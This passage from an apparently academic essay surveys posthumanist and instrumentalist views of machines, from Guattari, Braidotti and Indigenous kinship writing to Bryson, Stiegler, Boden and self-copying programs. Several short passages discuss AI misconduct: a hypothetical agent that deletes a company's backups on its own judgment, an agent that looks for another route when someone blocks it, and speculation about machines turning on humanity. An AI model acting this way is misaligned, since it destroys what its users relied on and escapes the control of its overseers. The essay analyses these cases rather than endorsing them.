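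Her definition of symbiosis allows for this, since it covers harmful relations, but her account of dependence is harder to reconcile with it. A machine that killed everyone today would soon have nobody to run the power stations, and would be as badly off as Anna Karenina's microbes. Even a machine that disobeyed people would still need them to replace its parts. The prediction therefore makes sense only for machines that have disconnected in Roden's sense, or that cannot foresee what they would lose. If machines have disconnected, they were never as permanently entwined with humans as Hayles says.

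It is also unclear why the machines would want us dead. If they condemned us for damaging the planet, they would be judging as human environmentalists do, and Hayles's own use of the umwelt should make her wary of assuming that. She could instead argue that if the machines needed a cool planet to keep running and people kept heating it, people would be an obstacle, whatever the machines thought of them. This argument, from instrumental convergence, supports the claim that such machines would try to stop us from burning fuel, but Hayles gives no reason to think they would most likely do so by killing everyone.

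In the IAI News article, Hayles suggests that as language models learn, they may develop a technological equivalent of awareness and start to pursue their own purposes, which would give us "Terminators for real". Awareness is a strange condition for her to add, because she has argued since *Unthought* that a system can interpret its situation and act on it without awareness. An unaware machine should therefore be able to pursue a harmful purpose too. On her account of neural networks, the same danger could arise more simply, because nobody specifies in advance what a trained network will do.

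According to Larsen, Hayles thinks that creative AI will need enough freedom to refuse a command when it judges the problem uninteresting, but that regulation must still protect human safety and rights. She then has to say how much freedom to refuse is safe, given what she expects from machines entirely free of our commands.

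## Machines as participants in a wider life

Hayles counts some machines as partners because they interpret their surroundings. Félix Guattari asked instead how machines come into existence and persist. A car can't build or repair itself, but cars have lasted for well over a century because people keep building, repairing and redesigning them. Guattari concluded that machines and the people around them belong to one process that reproduces itself. Others, above all the philosopher Rosi Braidotti, place machines within a life wider than human life.

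### From one machine to everything that keeps it going

Guattari (1995), in *Chaosmosis*, starts from Varela's distinction between autopoietic machines, which produce themselves, and allopoietic ones, which produce something else. According to Footnotes2Plato's *machinic heterogenesis and ecosophic futures thinking with felix guattari* (2024), Varela resisted extending the word "autopoietic" beyond cells and organisms, although sociologists had applied it productively to social systems. Guattari thought that whether a machine is autopoietic depends on how much one counts as part of it. His argument has four steps, which a lathe can illustrate.

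1. Taken alone, a technical machine is allopoietic. A lathe cuts metal parts for other things and does not replace its own worn bearings.
2. No machine lasts long alone. It wears out and breaks down, so it needs new parts, energy, plans and people who know how to run it. Those people retire, so somebody has to train others.
3. Taken together, the machines, people, plans and institutions do replace all of these. Toolmakers use lathes to make parts for new lathes, and colleges train new toolmakers.
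4. The whole therefore produces itself, and so it is autopoietic.

Guattari also thought Varela's definition left out the essential fact that organisms die and live on only through their descendants. He wanted to apply autopoiesis to lines of descent as well as to individuals, and machines have such lines. Each generation makes the last one obsolete, and a line can stop for centuries and start again. By his account, steam engines were children's toys in imperial China long before they drove factories. He recognised one large difference from organisms, which carry their genomes inside them. The plans for a machine exist apart from it, and engineers can use parts of them in quite different machines.

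His example of Concorde shows why he thought a single machine was too small a unit to study. The aircraft depended on workable plans, suitable materials, factories, a public that wanted supersonic travel and governments willing to pay for it. It flew between Paris and New York, but he wrote that it "remains nailed to the economic ground". The combination of conditions that had produced it did not go on to produce more.

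The first three steps are hard to dispute. The fourth fails by Maturana and Varela's own definition, because an autopoietic system must make its own boundary, and industrial society has nothing like a membrane. Guattari accepts this and describes "a more collective machinism without delimited unity". He can use a broader concept, but he then needs new reasons to think that biologists' findings about cells apply to it.

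He also goes further than the fourth step, writing that technical machines themselves become "ipso facto autopoietic" when considered together with people. This does not follow, since a whole can do things that its parts cannot. A cell makes itself, for example, though none of its water molecules can make themselves. Similarly, the lathe still cannot replace its own bearings, even when we take more of its surroundings into account.

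Footnotes2Plato supports Guattari by citing his example of a lock and key, which change each other through use. Guattari points out that the two never fit exactly, and that they keep working as they wear and rust, as long as the mismatch stays within a certain limit. However, a lock that wears down a key has not produced the key, so the example does not refute Varela's distinction.

### Making-together

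Beth Dempster, a Canadian researcher in environmental planning, later coined a term that fits the whole Guattari describes better than his own term does. Her paper *Sympoietic and Autopoietic Systems* argues that people often misunderstand complex systems because they model them on organisms. She modelled hers on ecosystems. Trees, fungi and insects keep a forest going together, but none of them controls it. She called such systems "sympoietic", meaning that they produce collectively and have no boundary of their own. Sympoietic systems evolve and can change in surprising ways, whereas autopoietic ones tend to be predictable and stable.

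Haraway was already using the word "sympoiesis" when a colleague told her about Dempster's 1998 master's thesis. She took up Dempster's point that people mistake many sympoietic systems for autopoietic ones, and thought it mattered for making damaged places livable again. Someone who thinks of a ruined forest as a joint product will ask which of its producers are missing, when they might otherwise wait for it to heal like a wounded animal.

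Guattari's network of lathes, toolmakers and colleges fits Dempster's description of a sympoietic system well. If we call the network sympoietic, Guattari's argument loses only the suggestion that industry resembles a giant cell.

It is less clear how far Haraway herself counts machines as kin. In 1985 she wrote of our "joint kinship with animals and machines". By 2003, in *The Companion Species Manifesto*, she was writing mainly about dogs, and she treated cyborgs as junior members of a much larger family. In her later work, making kin means forming ties that do not depend on descent, so that different beings can live and die well together. Klumbytė, in *Algorithmic Kinning*, extends this idea to intelligent machines and asks what part they play in making kin. Nothing in Haraway's idea rules this out, but it is hard to say what dying well would mean for a machine.

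### Machines within the living Earth

The largest whole machines could belong to is the planet. James Lovelock's Gaia hypothesis, which the American biologist Lynn Margulis helped to develop, holds that organisms and their surroundings together keep the Earth fit for life. Margulis and her son, the writer Dorion Sagan, described this whole as autopoietic, or self-producing, and included technology in it. In *Microcosmos* (1986), they presented machines as one of the newest ways DNA maintains itself and spreads.

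One objection to counting machines as participants in life is that they cannot reproduce without us. The English novelist Samuel Butler had already answered this in *Erewhon* (1872) by pointing out that red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. So needing help does not exclude something from life. But clover grows its own seeds and needs the bee only to carry pollen, whereas people and their equipment make every part of a machine.

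A beaver's dam is a closer comparison to machines. Beavers build and repair it, their descendants build more, and it changes the lives of everything in the pond. The dam is not alive, but it is part of how beavers live. Margulis and Sagan make it reasonable to see machines the same way, which is enough to correct the idea that technology stands outside nature.

Lovelock's *Novacene* (2019) makes a bolder claim about future self-programming machines, whose goodwill Hayles doubts. He expected them to think perhaps ten thousand times faster than people and to regard us roughly as we regard plants. He also hoped they would help keep the planet cool. If they did, they would take part in Gaia in a way that no dam does, because they would be acting to protect conditions they needed.

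In *The Posthuman*, Braidotti (2013) criticises Lovelock's original Gaia hypothesis of 1979 and the "deep ecology" movement for siding with the earth against industry. She argues that both thereby restore the division between natural and manufactured things that they hoped to overcome. This objection would fit *Novacene* poorly, because in that book manufactured things become the most capable members of Gaia.

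### Zoe and artificial intelligence

Braidotti tries to avoid that division from the start. She takes from the seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza the view that everything consists of one substance, so mind and body, or nature and culture, are not separate. She adds that this matter is alive in the sense that it organises itself. She uses "zoe", a Greek word for life, to mean life as "a dynamic and generative force" that is not specifically human.

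She takes the idea of "becoming-machine" from Guattari's work with the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze. It describes a playful relation to technology in which people no longer judge a device only by its usefulness. People and their devices merge into a new compound, which she compares to the symbiosis between an animal and its habitat. She also takes up Guattari's demand that people consider the three ecologies of environment, society and psyche together. For instance, she wants to trace the connections between the greenhouse effect, racism, the status of women and frantic consumption instead of treating each as a separate problem. She also draws on Maturana and Varela, who describe self and surroundings as shaping each other.

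The comparison with a habitat is a good one, because a river can be part of an otter's life without being alive. Zoe is harder to use, because if it runs through everything, including malaria parasites and landmines, it gives us no reason to prefer one compound of people and machines to another. Braidotti calls the relational structures she studies "normatively neutral", so the preference has to come from elsewhere, in practice from her commitments to equality and to a sustainable way of living, which a person could hold without believing in zoe.

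In *Posthuman Ethics for AI*, Braidotti (2025) admires technology but worries about its owners. She says people have never been "just human", because we all live intermingled with bacteria, plants and animals, and now with algorithms. She also describes AI as a statistical system that sorts people and treats those who differ from the dominant data as errors or noise.

Braidotti's remedy is to reimagine AI as "an agent of radical relationality", which marginalised groups might reclaim "as a tool for their own empowerment". The two descriptions are compatible, since a guide dog is an agent and also does a job. But a guide dog's handler owes it rest when it gets tired, whereas Braidotti names nothing that anyone owes to an AI system. She calls for regulation along the lines the European Commission has proposed, and for open access, decentralised networks and community-run projects. These proposals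 all concern what people owe one another, and they would make just as much sense if AI were only a tool.

### What the hammer takes part in

Guattari accepts that if a machine takes part in life simply because living people build and use it, then so does a hammer, though this looks like a damaging objection to his view. He calls simple tools such as the hammer "proto-machines". A hammer without its handle is mutilated, and if someone melts the head it is only a lump of metal. Seen together with the arm, the nail and the anvil, it brings to mind a guild of blacksmiths and the iron mines that supplied them. He suggests that the hammer's evolution since the Iron Age could fill an exhibition. He counts even a wall, because it separates an inside from an outside, but not a heap of stones.

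The hammer example does not refute him, but it shows that his idea of taking part covers nearly everything people make, so the idea by itself does not set AI apart.

Guattari distinguishes machines by their power of "enunciation", which is roughly what they can express or set going, rather than by their "vital autonomy", since a machine is not an animal. The number on a bank card is of no interest to its owner, but it makes a cash machine pay out. Signs like this can pass from one machine to another and trigger actions without anyone reading them. A hammer has no such power, a program that orders spare parts has some, and a program that helps design the chips for its own successors has a great deal.

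This distinction is useful because one can investigate how much a system sets going without people. However, it measures power and does not show whether the machine is alive or well disposed. Guattari observes that military inventions have wiped out empires, so a machine can participate fully in history and be a catastrophe for most of the people involved. He also expected that robots would soon produce other robots while people stood by to handle breakdowns. If the robots handled the breakdowns too, the whole system would no longer need us and would have disconnected in Roden's sense.

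Calling a machine a participant may also give people duties. Pasandi and Pasandi (2026) argue for this in *Alignment Is Not Enough*, drawing on Braidotti, Hayles and Haraway. They do not claim that any current AI system is conscious. They think nobody can verify whether one is, and that making rules depend on the answer leaves people unprotected in the meantime. They would base obligations on the depth of the relationship between a person and a system, in four tiers.

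One of Pasandi and Pasandi's cases is Replika, an app that offers artificial companions. In February 2023 the company changed the companions' personalities, and research they cite found that users' mental health deteriorated as a result. Their scheme would have required the company to prepare users for the change. That is a sensible rule, but it protects the users rather than the companions. Similarly, a council may owe neighbours some warning before it fells a much-loved tree, whether or not it owes the tree anything. Pasandi and Pasandi present their scheme as an account of moral standing for AI, but the Replika case does not support that claim.

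### Three arguments for kinship

Guattari believed that what he called "archaic societies" were better at mapping relations between people and things than modern Western ones. He illustrated this with the Legba of the Fon people of West Africa, which is at once a handful of sand, a god, an ancestor and a guardian of doorways. In *Making Kin with the Machines* (2018), Lewis, Arista and colleagues write from within Indigenous traditions instead of borrowing from them to illustrate a theory. They were answering a manifesto by Joi Ito, then head of the MIT Media Lab, and thought it still put human flourishing first.

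"Making Kin with the Machines" proposes a "circle of relationships" that would include AI. Its four authors insist that there is no single Indigenous theory of knowledge and that none of them speaks for a whole community. Three of them each argue from their own tradition.

Noelani Arista draws on Hawaiian tradition to argue for reciprocity between people and AI. In the story of Hāloa, the taro plant grows from the buried body of a stillborn child. His younger brother, also named Hāloa, tends the plant, and it feeds the generations that follow. Hawaiians still avoid arguing when poi, a food made from taro, is on the table. Arista suggests thinking of AI as "ʻĀIna", a play on *ʻāina*, the word for land, and treating it as people should treat whatever nourishes them. The standard is *pono*, a balance that is good for everyone in a relationship. At present, AI serves as a tool or slave that increases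 the *mana*, or power, of its developers. Arista thinks this upsets the balance among people as well as between people and machines, and that it threatens the earth.

Archer Pechawis bases his argument on Plains Cree, which classifies things as animate or inanimate. Some toys are animate only while a child plays with them, and a record player is animate although a radio is not. Things of both kinds have a place in the circle of kinship, so Pechawis believes that machines do too. When he raised this with friends from several Indigenous nations at a dinner party in 2018, most of them opposed it, some vehemently. One wrote to him afterwards that AI had so far developed as an "exploitative, capitalist technology". Keith Goulet, a Cree language expert whom he consulted, was more willing to agree and immediately explained which words for brothers, sisters, uncles and aunts would apply. But Goulet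 added that he would not treat a baby giraffe as he treats his grandchild.

Pechawis fears powerful AI systems that work for governments and corporations and carry on the values behind the genocide of Indigenous peoples, not a rogue machine that destroys humanity. One answer is for Indigenous programmers to build AI on their own principles, but he admits that they could produce only a tiny share of the world's systems, since Indigenous people make up about 5 per cent of the population in Canada and 2 per cent in the United States. He also imagines teaching Indigenous languages to a future self-aware AI and welcoming it into the culture. This would help only if the machine were free to act on what it learned, but the systems he fears would be working for governments and corporations.

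Suzanne Kite argues from a Lakota perspective, and her argument does not depend on how intelligent a machine is. In Lakota thought, stones are ancestors that see, know and speak. AI is made partly of materials from the earth, so anyone who enters a relationship with AI also enters one with the stones and the mines they came from. Spirits, in this view, come from a power outside us, and people can draw them out but cannot create them. Kite therefore rejects the familiar story of an inventor giving life to a machine and asks whether machines might already contain spirits.

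Kite differs sharply from Guattari, who holds that machines become autopoietic through their connection with people. In the Lakota view, a being's standing does not come from people. This view also differs from Braidotti's zoe because it treats each spirit as an individual.

Kite's account of kinship, unlike most posthumanist accounts, includes an obligation to give things up. In the *huŋká* ceremony, by which Lakota people make one another relatives, those who wish to take part must provide gifts and a feast, and should be ready to give away everything they own. A company that followed this model would have to ask what it had given back to the places where it mines. Kite does not offer a proof that stones have spirits, but readers who don't believe they do may still accept that companies should give something back, because mining harms people and rivers either way.

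### Kin or product?

Teresa Heffernan, a Canadian literary scholar, objects with good reason to grouping animals with machines as kin. A dog shares ancestors with us, can suffer, and would have an umwelt even if nobody had a use for it. A robot dog, which Lewis and colleagues count among our new relations, has a manufacturer and an owner. If a building containing hens and servers caught fire, rescuers would have a reason to save the hens for the hens' own sake. They might save the servers first if a hospital depended on them, but they would do so for the patients' sake.

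The comparison can also harm animals, because people have often excused cruelty to them by calling them mere mechanisms. Kite quotes the Dakota philosopher Vine Deloria Jr.: "Any damn fool can treat a living thing as if it were a machine." Deloria's complaint makes sense only if living things and machines differ, at least in how people ordinarily treat them.

The best reply to the charge that kinship erases the difference between animals and machines is that kin need not be alike or have equal claims. Goulet would accept an AI as a relative and still treat it differently from his grandchild, much as people have different duties to a daughter and to a second cousin. This answers the charge, but calling a machine kin means little until somebody specifies what we owe it.

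Meghan O'Gieblyn, an American essayist, worries instead about who benefits from talk of kinship. In *Donna Haraway's Utopian Promise* (The Yale Review, 2026), she writes that Haraway's "joint kinship" with machines now sounds like "corporate doublespeak". Clerks and paralegals work beside software that will probably replace them, while its sellers promise them freedom from drudgery, as dishwasher advertisements once promised housewives. The machine's apparent independence also hides the people it relies on, including contract workers in poorer countries who label training data for two dollars an hour. And Haraway's pleasure in confused boundaries is little help to a woman whose face somebody has put into a pornographic video, because she needs the law to distinguish clearly between her body and the copy.

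O'Gieblyn gives most of the reply herself. Haraway foresaw much of this in 1985, including insecure work that would move into the home and scatter workers too widely to organise easily. She was never especially enthusiastic about the devices. She wanted feminists to seize stories as tools that could help people imagine a different politics. O'Gieblyn thinks the manifesto still does this well, and that language models, which recombine what people have already written, make it more necessary.

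This is a fair defence of Haraway, but it gives up much of the participant view. If the cyborg was always a story for people to use, it is little help in deciding whether an actual chatbot is our kin. Guattari's argument helps O'Gieblyn's clerks and data workers more than the language of kinship does, because it draws attention to everyone whose work keeps a machine going, and who could therefore bargain over that work or refuse to do it.

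## Machines as tools that extend human bodies

Someone can doubt that machines are kin without returning to humanism. The French philosopher Bernard Stiegler thought that people have never been the self-contained beings humanists describe, because tools helped make people what they are. If he is right, a machine can be a tool and still change the person who uses it.

### How tools shaped their makers

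Aristotle observed that a natural thing such as a tree has the source of its growth within itself, whereas no manufactured thing does. Stiegler (1998), in *Technics and Time, 1*, argues that this distinction led philosophers to treat tools purely as means to ends, with no development of their own. He answers this view by turning to prehistory, relying heavily on the French prehistorian André Leroi-Gourhan.

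Leroi-Gourhan argued that our ancestors first stood upright, then made tools, and only later developed large brains. In his account, standing upright freed the hands from walking. The hands could then take over grasping from the mouth, which left the face free for speech. His main evidence was a small-brained skull found with stone tools in 1959. Anthropologists have since disputed whether this creature made the tools, but other fossils confirm that upright walking came long before large brains.

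Toolmakers made the earliest of these tools with one kind of blow, striking a pebble at a right angle to give it a sharp edge. Much later, they chose where to split a large flake from a lump of stone, then worked the flake into a shape they must have had in mind beforehand. The techniques changed so slowly that Stiegler finds it hard to picture people as their inventors. He thinks foresight and toolmaking developed together, since shaping a stone takes foresight and having tools makes foresight possible. He therefore writes that a prosthesis "is not a mere extension of the human body" but helps to make the body human.

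Tools also store what people learn. Roberts explains in *Stiegler Reading Derrida* that technical objects can preserve the lessons of experience, which genetic evolution cannot do. Stiegler calls this preservation "epiphylogenesis". A worked flint keeps the shape its maker gave it, so someone who never met the maker can copy it.

Pavanini (2024), in *Postphenomenology and Human Constitutive Technicity*, describes how this could have changed human bodies. Early toolmakers injured their fingers and spoiled tools when chipping stone. But once a group depended on stone tools, people who were good at making them had a better chance of raising children, who inherited some of the traits behind that skill. The surroundings people build also affect which weaknesses matter. Mild short-sightedness is no disability in a society without writing, but in a literate one, people who have it need glasses every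 day.

This is good evidence that tools in general shaped human beings. It is much weaker evidence about any particular device, because evolution is far too slow to have adapted people to smartphones. To explain recent technology, Stiegler needs the further idea that tools can both give people abilities and take them away. For example, satellite navigation helps drivers reach more places, but drivers who always follow it may never learn the routes.

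Pavanini applies this to the worry that AI diminishes us. He thinks people feel lessened when a computer does something they considered uniquely human because they imagine humans developed that ability without technology. Someone who accepts that human thought has always depended on tools has less reason to feel insulted. This may console people whose pride is hurt, but it does little for people who have lost work to AI, such as translators.

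### Servants that people own

Plain instrumentalists hold that tools serve goals people already have. In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2010) defends a version of this view. She defines a robot as anything artificial that turns perception into action in the real world, so a program that listens and talks counts as one. By "slave" she means a servant that somebody owns. She thinks such servants are useful as long as nobody is dehumanised. In her view, a robot can be a servant without being a person, and it would be wrong to let people believe that robots are persons.

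She had seen how easily people believe otherwise. In the mid-1990s she worked on a humanoid robot that did not work at all, yet well-educated colleagues kept telling her, unprompted, that it would be unethical to unplug it. She thinks people are unsure what makes them human, so they count anything that senses, acts, remembers and speaks as human too. The drawback is that people have limited time for friendship and may give it to machines.

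It also lets organisations avoid responsibility. Bryson's example is an unstaffed railway station, which may sell tickets in more languages than a small rural station with staff would. But when a train fails to make its scheduled stop at six on a Sunday morning, nobody is there to apologise or arrange a taxi to the airport. By choosing how much service to pay for, the railway company, not a machine, decided that passengers should go without help.

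Her title drew two objections. One is that "slave" is a demeaning word for a robot with a mind. In a 2016 addition to her blog post *clones should not be slaves* (2015), she agrees that nobody should own a being with moral claims on us. But she argues that whoever manufactures something will own it, so we should not manufacture such beings. The other objection is historical, and she has largely conceded it. In *The Robot Uprising*, an episode of the podcast Imaginary Worlds, she said she regretted the title because nothing she could say would stop people from thinking of slaves as humans who are owned.

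Petersen (2007) argues in *The ethics of robot servitude* that people could permissibly use machines as intelligent as themselves for unpaid labour, and could even design them to want to serve. Bryson would rather avoid this arrangement. Her position is easier to accept, but it depends on builders knowing how to leave out whatever would give a robot moral claims. She asks them to back up the robot's memory and mass-produce its body, so that nobody in a burning building would hesitate between saving the robot and saving a person. These measures would make the robot replaceable, but they would not show that it could not suffer. For that, she relies on builders having no reason to make it capable of suffering, and probably no means of doing so.

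For readers who dislike the idea of servants, Bryson suggests the "extended mind", a term from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. If a robot's only goals are those it takes from you, it is arguably an extension of yourself. This brings her close to the posthumanists, and she adds that robots may extend who we are as well as what we do. But she still assumes that the robot serves goals people already have, whereas Stiegler would expect it to change those goals. Her own fear that people will come to prefer predictable machines to one another suggests that he is right.

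### Code as writing

In *The Fallacy of Autonomous AI* (2024), Dominik Schlienger, a researcher in music and technology in Helsinki, starts from posthumanist ideas and reaches a conclusion like Bryson's.

1. Musicians treat the body as an instrument and an instrument as an extension of the body. A tool needs the body's movement in order to work, and a machine runs without it.
2. Human agency does not disappear at the machine end of this gradient. It moves elsewhere, and more people come to share in it. A player piano needs no one at the keys, for instance, but somebody composed the music and somebody else punched the roll.
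3. Computers run on code, which is writing in the sense of the French philosopher Jacques Derrida. Writing leaves a trace that others can use in another time and place, after its author has gone.
4. Writing has meaning only when people put it to use. Whatever meaning a running program makes therefore belongs with the people who wrote it, built the machine and set it going.
5. A computer thus extends human cognition as a hammer extends the hand. Anyone who faces a supposedly autonomous machine is really facing a person whose intentions may be hidden, and the machine is that person's proxy.

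In *My Mother Was a Computer*, Hayles had denied the third step, arguing that code can become unintelligible in a different programming language, whereas ordinary writing survives a move to a new context. Schlienger replies that a French text is unintelligible to most English speakers too, and that the hardware and operating system a program needs are part of its code. His argument is more convincing, because a program needs a particular machine much as a text needs a reader who knows the language.

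But Derrida's idea makes the fifth step harder to justify. If writing goes on working without its author, it can also have effects that the author never intended. If a law had effects that none of its drafters wanted, we would not call it their proxy. Schlienger shows that code has a human origin, but to call the machine a proxy, he also has to show that it carries out somebody's intentions.

He also misreads Hayles. He says she believes there is no essential difference between bodily existence and computer simulation. She included that claim in a list of assumptions in 1999, but she does not share it. A few pages after the list, she writes that her "nightmare" is a culture of people who treat their bodies as fashion accessories. In *My Mother Was a Computer*, which Schlienger also cites, Hayles writes that she is still committed to the importance of embodiment.

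Schlienger also presents Hayles as arguing for a conscious machine, although Hayles credits computers only with cognition that does not need consciousness. Even with these mistakes corrected, the two still disagree, because Hayles thinks some technical systems interpret things for themselves and Schlienger thinks only people do.

### Weights that nobody wrote

Schlienger writes that humans have written every line of software code. Programs now write code too, but trained networks were already a bigger problem for his argument. Engineers write the training program and choose the data, but nobody writes the network's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Usually nobody can say what a given weight is for.

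Schlienger addresses the related objection that his argument applies only to simple programs built from if/then rules. He replies that one might as well say that linguistics applies only to simple if/then meanings. In his view, all code and language rest on binary oppositions, and the complexity comes from the number of paths that signals can take. He adds that language models are the clearest case for a linguistic approach. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors argued that such models train only on the form of language and have no access to its meaning, so any meaning must come from people.

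The first part of this reply addresses complexity, but the difficulty with trained networks is authorship. A very large program written by hand would be complex and still have authors. The second part may be correct about meaning, but it makes the proxy harder to identify. If the meaning in a chatbot's answer comes from the people who wrote its training text and the person reading the answer, it does not come from the company that built the chatbot, which is the most likely candidate for the hidden person in Schlienger's fifth step.

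Bryson's version copes better with training. In slides for the *Ethics panel* at IJCAI, an international AI conference, she describes our relation to robots as "authorship", and her 2010 chapter includes indirect forms of it, such as specifying how a robot acquires its intelligence. However, including these forms weakens what "author" means. A gardener decides what to plant and where, but does not choose the shape of every branch. People who train a network started the process and could have refrained, which is a good reason to hold them responsible, but they do not necessarily know what they have made.

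### Things that people think with

Enactivists can treat machines as tools in another way, by saying that a smart object belongs to the body of someone who makes sense of the world, even though the object itself doesn't make sense of anything. Jelle van Dijk (2020), in *Post-human interaction design, yes, but cautiously*, argues for this view against fellow designers who describe smart products as companions with lives of their own. He thinks these designers have accidentally brought back humanism, because they apply its picture of a detached mind to an object when they describe it as an agent that observes, judges and then responds.

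Van Dijk imagines a small household robot with a camera and a trained network that outputs 1 when it sees a person and 2 when it sees a cat. Engineers chose these two categories because people and cats matter to them, although people say that the network learned the difference by itself. Before that, somebody decided which physical quality the sensor would measure and how finely, and built it to turn the result into a signal of, say, 0 to 5 volts. An animal's senses, by contrast, have no designer and evolved together with its ways of moving and staying alive.

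This identifies the human contribution to a trained network more precisely than Schlienger does, but it does not explain everything the network does. If most of the cats in the training pictures were lying on sofas, the network might partly learn to recognise sofas, and would then mistake a person on a sofa for a cat. The engineers would still have supplied the labels, but they would not have chosen or noticed the network's response to sofas.

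Van Dijk's best example is the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. He compares it to a James Bond spy camera disguised as a ballpoint pen, and says it is not a member of the household. It extends the senses of data scientists at companies that want to observe their customers. A family that thinks of the Roomba as a pet is unlikely to ask where the machine sends its data.

"Extension" is a loose word for this, however. Pavanini reports that the American philosopher Don Ihde distinguished four relations between people and technologies.

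- People perceive through some devices, such as a telescope, and hardly notice the device itself.
- They read others, such as a thermometer, for information about the world.
- They treat some as they would another person, as a child treats a doll.
- Others, such as a ventilation system, work in the background and change people's surroundings without attracting attention.

Only the telescope is clearly an extension of the body. Its user moves it and immediately sees the view change, which is the loop of perception and action that enactivists consider essential. A Roomba that runs while its owner is at work is more like the ventilation system. The data scientists don't perceive a living room through it either, because they read its records later, as they would read a thermometer. By enactivist standards, then, van Dijk's claim that the Roomba has no point of view of its own is stronger than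 his claim that it is part of someone's body.

Van Dijk wants designers to demand a different kind of AI, one that supports community instead of imitating a detached mind, but he does not describe how it would work. He calls his position a cautious posthumanism and says it could also be called "Humanism 2.0", because its concerns are ultimately human. Most critical posthumanists would resist that label, but his position takes little from the humanism they reject, because he sees humans as bodies that depend on animals and on one another.

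### Arrangements, proxies and software agents

The American anthropologist Lucy Suchman, as Schlienger reports, describes seemingly autonomous machines as "socio-material arrangements". With this phrase, she can include the many people behind a machine without making it part of anyone's body. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, looks independent because its owner picks up the socks and empties the bin, while engineers elsewhere send it new software. If they all stopped, it would soon get stuck. Guattari made a similar point about machines and their surroundings, but Suchman's phrase does not imply that the whole arrangement is alive.

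Schlienger combines Suchman's idea of the arrangement with his own idea of the proxy, although a proxy acts for somebody and an arrangement may have no one in charge of it. The vacuum cleaner's owner wants a clean floor and its maker may want data, so the machine is not simply a stand-in for either. "Arrangement" describes most machines more accurately, while "proxy" fits the narrower case in which a firm has made a decision and blames the algorithm for it.

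Both terms explain the unstaffed station better than the partner view does. Hayles could describe the passenger, the ticket machine and the managers who withdrew the staff as a cognitive assemblage. But calling the machine a cognizer draws attention to what it interprets, when the passenger's trouble began with the managers' decision. Someone who calls it a tool will ask who installed it and what they saved. Simondon had already remarked, in a passage that Schlienger quotes, that the significance of automation is more economic or social than technical.

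Autonomous software agents are the hardest case for this position. Such an agent receives a goal, then chooses and carries out the steps itself, sometimes for hours. Suppose a manager asks one to cut her company's storage costs, and overnight it deletes the backups, which were expensive and which nobody had told it to keep. Neither she nor the agent's developers decided this. Bryson would treat the agent as a tool that somebody misused or made badly, which is a sensible way to settle who pays. But to predict what the agent will delete next, the manager has to consider what it is trying to achieve and what information it has, which she never has to do with a hammer. She can do this without believing that the agent has a mind.

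Schlienger thinks that asking what AI does to us, instead of how we do AI, misunderstands technology. But a village has good reason to ask what a dam upstream will do to it, even though people build dams. Stiegler would also reject the contrast, since he thinks tools have been affecting us since before we were fully human.

A defender of the tool view could compare the agent to a car whose brakes have failed, which is dangerous but still only a car. The comparison is fair if the agent merely malfunctions, but a capable agent might look for another way to continue when someone blocks it, which a runaway car does not do.

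## Whether a machine can be alive, or mean anything without being alive

Van Dijk and Schlienger can call a machine a tool, however resourceful it is, because they think that nothing means anything to it. For enactivists, this follows from a short argument:

1. Only living things make sense of a world.
2. Present machines are not alive.
3. Therefore present machines make sense of nothing.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Some researchers in artificial life think software can be alive. Hayles accepts that computers are not alive but denies that meaning requires life.

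### What it takes to metabolise

Maturana and Varela thought that people could in principle build a living thing. In *Is Metabolism Necessary?*, the British philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (1998) agreed, but argued that nobody could do it in software. She was answering researchers such as Thomas Ray, a tropical botanist who wrote Tierra, a program in which strings of code copy themselves and compete for computer memory. Some strings lost their copying instructions and survived as parasites by using their neighbours' instructions. Ray regarded such strings as new forms of life.

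People can describe most of the usual signs of life, such as reproduction and evolution, without mentioning matter or energy. Metabolism is the obvious exception, and Boden distinguishes three possible meanings of the word.

- **Depending on energy.** Ray's strings pass this test, because they vanish if somebody unplugs the computers.
- **Having one's own supply of energy to spend on behaviour.** Programs only simulate such supplies, but some robots have real ones. Around 1950 Grey Walter built two mechanical "tortoises", Elmer and Elsie, which moved around the floor and broke off now and then to recharge their batteries.
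- **Using energy to build and maintain one's own body.** A cell makes the molecules that it consists of, stores spare energy in chemical form and gets rid of its waste. No program does this, and neither did any robot that Boden knew of.

Boden argues that biologists mean the last of these, because one of the main things they have to explain is how a creature's body comes to exist and keeps going. Her test case is the computer game *Creatures*, whose pets had about 1,000 simulated neurons and 255 simulated chemicals, including a model of how a body uses glucose. The game's main designer considered the pets primitive forms of life. Boden replies that there is no actual glucose, so there is no actual metabolism. She would accept an artefact with an exotic biochemistry of its own, even one not based on carbon.

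Ray could say that she has simply chosen the definition that excludes his strings. But her choice suits the enactivist argument, which depends on a creature having something to lose. When one of the game's pets starves, the program changes some numbers and the computer runs as well as before, whereas a cell carries out its own processes and falls apart when it starves.

Maturana and Varela would also have excluded the pets, because they held that a living thing must produce itself in physical space. For the same reason, they did not regard their own computer model of a cell as alive. *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (2004) nevertheless applies their theory to a glider, a small pattern that travels across a grid as squares switch on and off by a fixed rule. This is a good way to find out what the theory implies, but it doesn't make the glider alive, because a model need not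 have the properties of what it models.

### Programs that copy themselves

The best evidence for life in software comes from an experiment at Google. Ray had started Tierra with a self-copying program he wrote by hand. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) asked whether such programs would arise if nobody supplied one.

They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. For most of the work, they used a very simple programming language in which only 10 of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, such as one to copy a byte from one place to another. The computer then repeated three steps.

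1. It picked two programs at random and joined them end to end.
2. It ran the result as a single program. Instructions and data share the same string, so a program can overwrite itself and its partner.
3. It cut the string in half and returned both halves to the soup.

No rule rewarded programs for copying themselves or for anything else, yet self-copying programs took over the soup in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds. The researchers detected a takeover by compressing the whole soup, since a soup full of copies compresses far more than a random one. One copier was a short loop that read a byte, wrote it into the partner's half and moved on to the next. It wrote its copy backwards, but the copy still worked because the program read the same in both directions.

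Copiers that happened to be in the soup at the start probably explain few of these takeovers. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues stopped another 1,000 runs after 128 rounds and found only 3 takeovers. That is often long enough for a copier to spread, since 22 per cent of runs of this length ended in a takeover when they planted one hand-written copier in each soup. When they switched off random mutation and fixed the order in which programs met, about half of the long runs still ended in a takeover. They concluded that copiers arise mainly because programs rewrite themselves and one another.

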